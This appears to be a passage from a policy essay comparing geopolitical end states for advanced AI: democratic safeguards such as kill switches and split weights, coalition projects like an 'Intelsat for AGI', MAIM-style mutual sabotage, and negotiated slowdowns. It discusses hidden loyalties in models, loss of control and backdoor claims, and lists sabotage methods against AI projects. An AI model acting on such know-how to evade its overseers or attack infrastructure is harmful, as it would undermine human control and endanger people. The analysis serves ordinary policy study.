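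Dario Amodei worries about a Chinese lead, but he doesn't claim that the democracies are ready. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls it deeply unclear whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive.

### What a state would need before it led

A useful test is to imagine the night of martial law in Seoul with robots instead of soldiers outside the National Assembly. A person or a machine would have to refuse the order, someone outside the president's circle would have to find out about it, and someone would need the power to stop the machines.

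The state would need a law requiring every AI in its service to refuse orders to suspend elections or detain legislators, whoever gives them. It would also have to prevent the president or a chief executive from retraining these AIs on their own authority, perhaps by requiring approval from officials whom neither can dismiss. Until auditors can reliably detect hidden loyalties in AIs, the safest course is to keep people in some of the posts where a refusal matters, such as those in the units that guard the capital, even if robots would do the work better.

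Discovery requires auditors who answer to neither the company nor the president, with access to weights and training data and the authority to block a model. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leading companies are instead creating a national structure to govern themselves. Such a structure might catch a careless engineer, but it would be bad at catching the executives who run it. The legislature and the courts would also need AI about as good as the president's, since a judge with an older model may not understand what a newer one has done. Giving allied governments a share of control would add people outside the country who could object.

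Citizens would need an income that doesn't depend on their rulers' goodwill, for example through a legal right to part of the earnings from AI. Otherwise, once nobody needed their labour, they might still have the vote but little to bargain with.

Some of these measures would take time, and a government two months ahead may decide it can't spare it. They would be much easier to adopt earlier, while no one yet knows who will be giving the orders. Once a few people have sole use of the strongest AI, everyone else would have to ask them to give it up.

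## Government of AI by a coalition of states

Coalition governance is an end state in which a group of states jointly controls the most advanced AI and sets the terms for others. One reason to want it is that a president who shared control of the AI with other governments would find it harder to turn it against the legislature. Another is that a group of allies has more chips, money and researchers than any one of its members, so it may be able to stay ahead for longer.

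A coalition could take two forms. Friendly countries could form a bloc, roughly like NATO, that stays ahead of its rivals and decides what outsiders must do to share the benefits. Or governments could build AGI together in a project open to their rivals, roughly like the International Space Station, where Russians and Americans live together.

### The entente strategy

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) proposes an "entente strategy" for a coalition of democracies. The democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build bigger systems quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines away from their adversaries. They would use the resulting military superiority to put pressure on other countries, and would offer a share in the benefits of AI to any country that supported their effort to promote democracy. Brazil, for example, might get the best medical AI for its hospitals. As more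 countries joined, the holdouts would become more isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer.

Amodei compares offering other countries the benefits of AI to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. AI is also much easier to repurpose than a reactor.

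In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei writes that if the coalition achieved predominance, it could also contain autocracies and limit what they do to their own people with AI. He also worries more about the democracies themselves. He says they should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries, which rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home.

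The most detailed version came in June, in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips freely, coordinate their safety rules, defend each other against hostile AI, and perhaps approve new drugs together. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, a condition the Chinese Communist Party could hardly accept without feeling that it had given up some of its authority over China.

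Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In the first, the United States has tightened its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so when an American company makes a big advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. The lead attracts partners to the American coalition, which enlarges the market for American AI and makes the lead easier to keep.

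In the second future, Washington has not acted. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China gets more out of AI because its companies and armed forces adopt it faster. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres in many poorer countries, which gives Beijing influence over those countries' economies.

Anthropic's confidence in the first future rests on the American lead in chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. But the huge gap in chips has so far produced only a modest gap in models. Epoch AI puts that gap at seven months on average, and it would have to roughly double or triple for the first future to come about. Anthropic blames smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation for keeping the gap small, and thinks closing these loopholes would widen it. That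 may be right, though Anthropic would also gain commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind.

Other well-connected Americans want something similar. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) urged Washington to start working very hard with its allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, co-wrote the paper.

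A bloc has begun to form around Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, although it doesn't yet control any AI. Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands joined in June 2026, bringing it to more than 20 supporters, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). The US government committed $50 million, less than 0.05% of what American investors put into AI in 2024.

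By August the partnership had started to look more like a bloc. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, reported on a draft American letter to 35 countries that had signed up to Pax Silica or a related statement. Under the draft, these countries could not also join China's rival framework for AI. In November the United States, India and eight other countries signed a declaration on protecting their supply chains (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). Amodei's coalition would need far more, above all a promise of mutual defence.

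### How China might respond

Bauschard asks what a lead is in and how large it is, and both questions apply to a coalition as much as to America alone. A specific gap would matter much more than a place on a leaderboard. China would have a serious advantage, for example, if it could use AI to attack American weapons and American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic discusses is in models, and Anthropic accepts that faster Chinese adoption could outweigh it.

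Sources disagree about how China would respond as the coalition pulled ahead. Bauschard warns that a large lead, which Americans may see as a margin of safety, could convince China that it has little time left to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks a large American lead offers the best prospects for productive talks on safety.

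Which of them is right depends a good deal on what China expects to happen if it gives in. As the coalition's lead grows, its offer becomes harder to refuse, but like the deal Aschenbrenner proposes, the offer rests on a promise that China couldn't enforce. The Intelligence Rising facilitators wanted each side to promise to leave the other's system of government alone, whereas Amodei raises the possibility that people can't accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. A Chinese leader who read that would have little reason to expect a comfortable place in the coalition.

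*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* suggests that a country worried about its safety should choose its adversaries by how aggressive they are abroad rather than by whether they are autocracies, since autocracy describes how a government treats its own people. Amodei could answer that intentions change, and that a country with powerful AI could overpower its neighbours whatever it originally intended. But a coalition that judged countries by their conduct abroad could at least offer terms that Beijing might accept.

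In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the strategy even for people who care only about American security. Like other plans for winning the race, the strategy fails if the winner can't control its AI.

### A joint project modelled on Intelsat

Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. America had enough money and a large enough technical lead to build one alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that America chose to work with partners because it wanted to win over developing countries in its contest with the Soviet Union, and imposing its own system would have served that aim poorly.

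The founders, among them several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, signed an interim agreement in 1964. America received 60.1 percent of the votes, mainly because it made so many international telephone calls, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed America's votes plus an additional 12.5 percent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, the additional 12.5 percent fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay a satellite launch but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The network reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

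Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this design and calls the result "Intelsat for AGI". The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Taiwan is essential too, but Forethought leaves it out to make it easier for China to join. Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse to have China as a founder, but China could buy a stake later.

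The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would agree not to train any model of their own with more than 10²⁷ calculations unless the project approved it and could check that the model wouldn't automate AI research. The aim is a monopoly on AGI that gives the project time to slow down when the technology becomes dangerous.

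Half the chips would be in America and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part of them, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them.

### Who could block a decision

America would own 52 percent of the project, the other eight founders would share 15 percent, and countries in good standing would share 10 percent. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. A country's votes would be proportional to its stake. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model or what principles to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

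Suppose that countries buy the whole 23 percent, every stake carries votes, and the eight smaller founders have equal shares.

| Who votes no | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | Fails | Fails |
| Three other founders | 5.6% | Passes | Passes |
| Four other founders | 7.5% | Passes | Fails |
| Every country that isn't a founder | 33% | Passes | Passes |

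Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands could together stop America from deploying a model. The non-founders, including China, India and France, couldn't do so even if they all voted together, because the nine founders hold 67 percent of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed to approve a deployment. The project is open to rivals, but if China joined it, it would be giving up its own race to AGI for a minority stake in an American-led effort.

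Companies can buy stakes but get no votes. If they bought the whole 23 percent, countries would hold the other 77 percent, and America's 52 percent stake would give it 67.5 percent of the votes. America would then meet the two-thirds rule alone, and only the founders' veto would stop it from making every decision by itself. Forethought's own draft treaty leaves that veto out. This looks like an oversight, but governments would need to fix it before they signed.

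Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that the project can get most of the benefits of international control by giving other countries real influence over a few major decisions and letting America run the rest. Voting weights would also stay fixed. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that if votes followed population, a country might use AGI to create millions of digital citizens and outvote everyone else.

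Profits would also be divided by ownership share. If the project earned $1 trillion a year, America would receive $520 billion, or about $1,500 per American, in return for its investment. Countries in good standing would together receive $100 billion without investing anything. Half would be split equally among countries and half by population. With 190 countries and eight billion people, each country would get about $260 million plus $6 a person. That would come to about $26,000 for each of Tuvalu's 10,000 people but less than $7 for each Indian.

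To stay in good standing, a country would have to avoid large training runs and not attack members. It would get access to some of the project's models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

### The CERN alternative

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is a more familiar model. *AI relevant regulation CERN* describes the laboratory's council, to which each of the 23 member states sends two delegates, one for its government and one for its scientists, so Germany has as many delegates as Slovakia. America would be unlikely to accept such equality in a project that relied mostly on American chips and companies.

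Supporters of a "CERN for AI" usually borrow CERN's idea of pooled research rather than its exact rules. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage favours a single civilian project that combines the resources of many countries and companies, possibly at several sites. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European version. Member countries would control the project, at first those of the European Economic Area and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. One expert board would oversee the project's mission and another its scaling and deployment. Tiers of membership could let more countries join later without giving all of them the sensitive technology. CFG's *CERN for AI* proposes putting the researchers in one place and the computers in up to five others.

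A coalition without the US and China would be another competitor in the race, though perhaps a more careful one. It might also give Europeans bargaining power. Forethought imagines US allies threatening to build an "Airbus for AGI" if the US refuses to share control.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that political agreement has to come before a shared laboratory, which can't take its place. To protect the ozone layer, governments first agreed in principle, in the Vienna Convention, and then worked out the detailed controls with experts. The essay also doubts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would merge their work, given that their representatives wouldn't hold hands at a summit in Delhi.

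Intelsat is the closer match, because AGI would be a commercial product as well as a scientific one. But neither organisation had to share a weapon. Armed forces built their own satellites for secret messages, whereas the same AGI could design a vaccine and plan an invasion.

### Would a coalition hold together?

Members would be tempted to cheat. If the coalition denied China chipmaking machines, Dutch and Japanese manufacturers would lose a large customer, while every member would enjoy the extra security. Each member would be better off quietly making exceptions while the others kept the ban. A joint project could reduce this temptation by ordering so many chips that its suppliers lost nothing, but Pax Silica has no comparable budget.

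Free-riding is less of a problem, because a country that collects its share of the profits and builds no AGI of its own is doing what the coalition wants.

A greater danger is that America stops sharing. Kill switches and divided weights would help only if they still worked when a dispute began. Half the chips would be on American soil, so the allies would have to act before soldiers could occupy the data centres there and disconnect the switches. But making the switches easy to use would also make a shutdown in error or in anger more likely. If any founder could shut the project down alone, and each had a 2 percent chance a year of doing so for either reason, the chance of a shutdown in any given year would be about 17 percent.

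America's bargaining position might also improve with time. In Intelsat, everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the allies accepted poor terms in 1964 in exchange for a promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped America's share of the votes at 40 percent. Forethought's project would also begin with an interim agreement, lasting until 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever came first. But AGI could make the leader stronger every month, and Forethought accepts that America may then be less willing to give up influence. The allies have the most bargaining power now, while America still needs Dutch machines to get advanced chips, so they should ask for their vetoes before AGI exists.

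Outsiders could try to catch up. The Soviet rival to Intelsat, Intersputnik, stayed small, but most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic, so Moscow had little need for a global network. China, by contrast, has strong reasons to want its own AGI. The limit of 10²⁷ calculations would also become less effective as software improved. If developers get twice as much from the same chips every six months, as Sytsma estimates, a training run one-tenth that size would produce an equally capable model after about 20 months. The project would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting smaller data centres.

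Outsiders might also attack. Forethought thinks that after a large intelligence explosion, the first AGI project could become a world government in practice, whether or not anyone planned it. Countries that saw this coming might steal the weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres. A joint project leaves fewer countries outside and gives the rest something to lose. Like the Baruch Plan, though, it requires the main rival to stop first and trust the coalition afterwards.

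An election could undo either form of coalition. America joined the Paris climate agreement, left it, rejoined and left again within ten years. Amodei's coalition of fully sovereign states would be just as easy to leave, and allies that had relied on American AI instead of building their own would have few alternatives. A joint project would be harder to abandon if America had agreed to put its data centres and weights in several countries, because a new president would have to take them back as well as cancel a treaty.

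### One project or several

Even people who design plans for a single AGI project don't agree that it's a good idea. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one Western project with several competing ones and tentatively concludes that merging them would probably do more harm than good.

Merging would reduce racing between Western companies, since they would no longer compete. Its effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling the companies' chips might lengthen their lead over China and allow a longer pause for safety, but China might respond by merging its own projects. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

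A single project could also be more or less secure than several companies. If three companies each had an independent 20 percent chance of having their weights stolen, there would be about a 49 percent chance that at least one did. A single project would have fewer sites to protect and more money to protect them, but its weights would be more valuable, so China would try harder to steal them, and perhaps sooner.

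Forethought's doubts are mainly about power. When several companies compete for customers, they sell good AI to the rest of the world and have an incentive to expose one another's faults. A single project could keep its best systems to itself. It could adopt rules against this, but a government could drop those rules much more easily than it could revive competitors that no longer existed.

The later Intelsat proposal partly answers this objection, because foreign governments with vetoes are a better check than one president acting alone. Forethought now tentatively prefers an international project to the other feasible options, but concentration of power is still among its main hesitations when it compares the project with well-regulated private companies. Whether a joint project is the better choice may therefore depend on what Washington would do otherwise. If it was about to take over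 the leading laboratories, its allies should press for a joint project with real vetoes. If it was willing to leave several companies in business, a coalition could set common safety rules and inspect their data centres without merging the companies.

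## A standoff in which rivals deter each other

If no coalition forms, or if America and China each lead one, several powers may have advanced AI at about the same time. They might settle into a standoff in which none lets another pull decisively ahead. America and China could both use AGI in their hospitals and armies, for example, but each would know that if it rushed to build superintelligence, the other would attack its data centres.

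The best-known version of this standoff is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals respond with preventive sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat MAIM as an alternative to racing, because mutual deterrence would slow both sides down.

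### Why a rival would attack

Part of the motive is the fear that a rival's superintelligence will disarm everyone else, which Katzke and Futerman also describe as the motive for a preventive attack. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a rival that lost control of its AI would be just as dangerous, so China would have reason to stop an American project whether or not America could control the result. They therefore think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. It doesn't need a treaty to begin, since intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology.

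This reasoning depends on superintelligence being able to overcome nuclear deterrence. If it can't, as Fearon expects, China has much less reason to risk a war over a data centre. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that the stakes of the whole competition depend on this question. The danger of a rival losing control would remain, but a government would have to take that danger very seriously to attack a nuclear power over it.

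The attacks would follow an escalation ladder, and starting at the bottom would give the other side a chance to back down before anyone dies. A state would begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, and then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. If those failed, it could fire missiles at the data centres, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. Oscar Delaney's review of the debate for IAPS adds the possibilities of hiring local criminals to cut cables, killing leading researchers, and setting off a nuclear weapon high above the country to wreck its electronics.

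Much of this is feasible today. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the idea, points out that frontier AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The proposal also includes measures to keep the standoff stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they couldn't tolerate and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and learn to distinguish a dangerous project from one that only runs chatbots. They would avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that looked like preparation for a rush to AGI, and eventually they would admit inspectors.

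Some of this advice conflicts with ordinary security. IAPS notes that someone who wanted MAIM to work might prefer American companies to stay below the highest security level, so that China could still see what they were doing and sabotage it. But a laboratory that Chinese agents can enter is also easier for other thieves to enter, and *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

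### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear balance in which each side could absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes nuclear deterrence as central to why America and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. MAIM works differently from MAD in almost every respect.

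| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat puts at risk | Cities, armies and most of the population | AI projects at first, then possibly much more |
| What sets off a response | A nuclear attack | Research that could lead to dominance |
| How a government sees it | Radar and satellites detect missiles in flight | Spies and analysts infer it from partial evidence |
| Time to respond | Minutes | Months or more, according to supporters; perhaps only days or weeks, according to critics |
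| How the threat deters | It promises punishment after an attack | It promises to stop the project before it succeeds |

Under MAIM, building superintelligence is itself an offence, whereas under MAD America can tolerate thousands of Russian warheads as long as Russia doesn't fire them. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, the political scientist Mazarr objects that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, because nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, while MAIM relies on both sides being ready to strike first.

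Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades an opponent that an act will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that the consequences will outweigh the gains even if the act succeeds. A bank vault deters theft by denial, while the threat of prison deters it by punishment. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, classifies sabotage of an AI project as denial. Denial is often less likely to escalate than punishment, but it may not deter a determined opponent unless failure is almost certain.

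Supporters haven't always distinguished between the two. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* recommends making clear that a rival's destabilising project "will provoke retaliation", which sounds like punishment. It also describes MAIM as a way to maintain strategic advantage, which a Chinese reader would be unlikely to see as an offer of balance.

By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja were playing down the nuclear comparison, which they called a teaching aid. They now compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb. Critics had objected that the victim of a cyberattack might not know whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, because the sabotage stops the project either way. That is true of the sabotage itself, but uncertainty about the attacker could still start a war. If Russian hackers wrecked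 an American training run, Washington might retaliate against China.

### Knowing when to strike

Deterrence works only if each side knows what it must not do and can tell when the other has done it. Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation. Using AI as an assistant, as researchers do today, would be permitted.

A company can cross this line gradually. Suppose AI does 30 percent of its research in January, 60 percent in June and 90 percent in December, while a few engineers still sign off on the results. Beijing would have no obvious day on which to attack. Strategists call this salami slicing, and Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, consider it one of the main differences between MAIM and MAD, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable.

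Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would know if the grid went down, whereas with AI research a government would be unsure both where the line is and whether its rival has crossed it.

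Observing a rival's progress is therefore the harder part of deterrence. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. A government could also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China was rushing to build superintelligence.

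Even if mistakes are rare, the chance of at least one false alarm grows over time. Suppose each government reviews the other's progress once a month, with a 1 percent chance each time of mistaking harmless work for a bid for dominance. Over five years they would make 120 reviews, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 70 percent. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, that chance would be about 11 percent. These rates are invented, and a false alarm might lead only to an angry phone call, but a standoff meant to last for decades would need very good intelligence or very patient leaders.

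Inspections would help a great deal. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to get them, but MIRI points out that this is circular. China can't credibly threaten to attack when America crosses a line if it needs inspections to tell whether America has crossed it. It would have to threaten something else, such as data centres with no known link to dangerous research, and America would have good reason to resist that sort of blackmail.

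AI research may also move too fast for a rival to respond. A rival might need two months to notice, one to decide and two to carry out sabotage, which would be soon enough if AI took six months to get from autonomous research to superintelligence, but not if it took three weeks. Abecassis thinks the shorter time is plausible, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections run from months to years. They add that inspections would let states agree on earlier red lines, with more margin for error. Until states do so, a government that fears a fast jump has a reason to strike early, and a rival that knows this has a reason to strike even earlier.

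### Whether sabotage would stop anything

The standoff depends on each side being able to disable the other's project, and the milder attacks may only delay it. Engineers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to an earlier copy if someone corrupts the model. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. Abecassis has taken part in war games in which America and China sabotaged each other's AI, and had yet to see an attack halt development. Both sides continued, but more slowly. If each slowed the other equally, whoever was ahead would probably stay ahead.

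Missiles would do more damage, but Mazarr says neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The critics also expect a determined country to put computers underground or spread training across many sites.

Supporters reply that both defences are slow and expensive, and would take time and money away from research. Someone defending the paper in the discussion of Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests threatening any large underground data centre while its owner is still building it. This is one of the better replies, because a stadium-sized excavation is much easier to see than an algorithm. Sabotage could also work by undermining trust. If China claimed to have hidden a backdoor in an American model, the Pentagon might not dare to use the model for anything important, even if the claim were false.

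Still, the attacks a government could most credibly threaten are the least likely to stop a project. A threat to hack into data centres is credible because everyone expects such attacks. A nuclear explosion above Kansas might set American AI back by years, but few people would believe that China would order one.

### The temptation to make a dash

An essay from Australia's Lowy Institute argues that deterrence fails with AGI because of the first-mover advantage. If the winner gains lasting supremacy and the other side loses its sovereignty, each has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system first. The essay calls this the "suicide region", where both governments know the technology could destroy them but fear losing the race more. No company would sell a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding, but a government might accept those odds if it thought the alternative was certain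 defeat.

The Lowy argument works better against MAD than against MAIM. It depends on the assumption that a state can respond to a rival's dash only by making one too, but under MAIM it can also stop the rival. A Chinese leader who was confident of doing that wouldn't have to gamble on an unsafe system. If sabotage only delays the rival, though, the argument regains most of its force.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, raised a related difficulty in 2025, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A country loses its programme whether it halts or is attacked, so the threat of attack gives it little reason to halt. Suppose domination is worth 100 to a country and a shared standoff is worth 60. If the country would still have 60 after trying for domination and failing, even a 10 percent chance of success raises its expected score to 64, so it should try.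 If sabotage and its aftermath would leave it with only 30, it should try only when its chance of success is above about 43 percent.

Deterrence therefore works only if a failed dash leaves a country worse off than restraint would. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the country would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that by ignoring every warning it would prove its hostile intentions and justify harsher measures. But harsher measures are punishment, and MIRI warns that relying on punishment brings a much higher risk of uncontrolled war. Fear of losing control of the AI would also discourage a dash. With the same numbers, and disaster valued at zero, a country that saw more than a 40 percent chance of a successful dash ending in disaster would prefer the standoff even without any threat from its rival.

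### The risk of war

An attack meant to stop one project might escalate. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that an American superintelligence was a smaller risk than nuclear war, and do nothing. Washington could encourage that decision by threatening massive retaliation for any attack on its data centres. Wildeford and Delaney consider this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear understandings between the two sides.

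Mazarr considers escalation the worst problem. He and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's laboratories with near paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that clear warnings and gradual steps would reduce it. They are right that a frightened government might attack without a doctrine, but a doctrine can also make an attack more likely by giving generals plans, targets and a respectable reason to attack. Other researchers at RAND have examined six ways AI could contribute to a war, and think it probably won't cause one.

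IAPS offers a rough estimate of how likely the standoff is to slow AI development. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that America will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is about 25 percent. These numbers are guesses, but they help show where people disagree. Presumably, Hendrycks would raise all three and Mazarr would lower at least the first two.

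Whether a standoff is desirable depends partly on how hard alignment is and how bad a nuclear war would be. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept a few missile strikes to get that pause, while someone who thinks alignment is going well and that a nuclear war would ruin the long-term future would not.

### A standoff without sabotage

Mazarr proposes a different balance, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. America and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would watch the other closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its power grids, networks and data centres hard to disable. Frelinger and Mueller want similar resilience, modelled on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry.

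MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable, while Mazarr wants to disperse, hide and harden them. If America followed his advice and China believed in MAIM, China would see those preparations as a threat.

Which approach makes more sense depends mainly on how AI improves. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between a discovery and a finished product. In that case nobody gets far enough ahead to dominate, and threats of sabotage add danger for little benefit. But if AI research suddenly speeds up and returns don't diminish, a six-month lead could become overwhelming, and well-protected data centres would keep rivals from stopping the leader. A promise not to attack would then be very hard to keep.

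### An end state or a delay

MAIM's designers don't expect it to be permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch a way out of the standoff in which AI eventually takes over AI research, but slowly and under the supervision of several governments. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that sabotage can maintain the standoff "for some years" until states can verify what their rivals are doing.

A standoff based on espionage and sabotage isn't stable in the sense used for the other end states, because a country that thought it could secretly rush to build AGI would gain by trying, and one bad intelligence report could end the standoff. New technology would also weaken it over time. At the rate of software progress Sytsma estimates, a job that takes a 1,000-megawatt data centre today would take about one megawatt in five years. Satellites can easily find a 1,000-megawatt data centre, but a one-megawatt site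 could fit in the basement of an office block.

To make the standoff last, governments would have to set limits at an earlier stage of AI development, on activity they can observe. MIRI suggests limiting the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, though this would delay some of AI's benefits. Both sides would need inspectors, so that neither had to guess what the other was doing, and a way to raise concerns about a suspicious project before attacking it. The agreement would also have to include other powers. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models, and Russia would have no reason to respect a balance that only Washington and Beijing had agreed to.

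## A negotiated slowdown

A standoff can last only if both governments set limits they can observe and let inspectors check them. Two governments that did this could drop the threats of sabotage and negotiate a slowdown, an agreement among rivals to limit how fast or how far AI capabilities advance. Each side would then hold back because it can see the other doing the same, rather than because it fears an attack, as under MAIM.

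### A halt, a cap and a speed limit

People who call for a "pause" may mean different restrictions. A halt stops everyone from training a more capable model. Hospitals could keep using existing models but wouldn't get better ones. A cap sets a level of capability that nobody may exceed, such as the ability to do AI research without human help, and allows work below it. A speed limit lets capabilities rise only at an agreed rate, so it would prevent an intelligence explosion but not superintelligence.

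The kind of restriction also affects who gains. Suppose American models are seven months ahead of Chinese ones and both countries progress at the same pace. If both countries halt development, the gap in capability lasts as long as the halt does. If they agree on a cap at the present American level, China reaches it in seven months and America's lead is gone. If both continue at half speed, China needs 14 months to reach the present American level, so the lead doubles. An American negotiator therefore has reason to prefer a halt or a speed limit, and a Chinese negotiator has reason to prefer a cap, even if they agree completely about the danger.

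### Why a slowdown needs an exit

All of these restrictions get harder to maintain over time, because chips become cheaper, software needs fewer of them, and anyone running a secret project has more time to finish it. Governments also change their minds. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, points out that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last one broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

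A long delay would also leave people exposed to dangers that AI might help prevent, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Alexander expects the risk from AI to fall as alignment research continues, while these other risks add up. He thinks further delay will start to do more harm than good decades from now, not centuries.

A slowdown is therefore a means to another goal, and anyone proposing one has to say what would end it. Requiring evidence that people can trust the next generation of AI is better than setting a fixed date, because the safety research may not be finished by then. But the governments and companies best placed to judge that evidence would also benefit from ending the slowdown.

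### Plan A

The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in July 2026. They recommend a course they call Plan A, which the AI Futures Project described at launch as "the least bad plan we currently know of". They present it as a story because they think most policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a believable account of how they succeed.

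Hamamoto (2026) summarises the story in *What Is AI 2040?*. By 2028, AI is the biggest issue in the American presidential election. Without a deal, companies would fully automate AI research in 2030, and superintelligence would soon follow. In 2029 the new president proposes a deal to China, which accepts. Chinese leaders are worried about unemployment, rogue AI, and what America might do to them if it got superintelligence first. Alexander adds that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement for China.

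Both countries stop all new training for the first year while they count their chips. Most other countries join them in a group called the Consortium. Research starts again in 2030 under four principles:

- Buy time. Developers slow down whenever they need to in order to be confident that the next step is safe.
- Make research transparent. Companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, although customers' conversations stay private.
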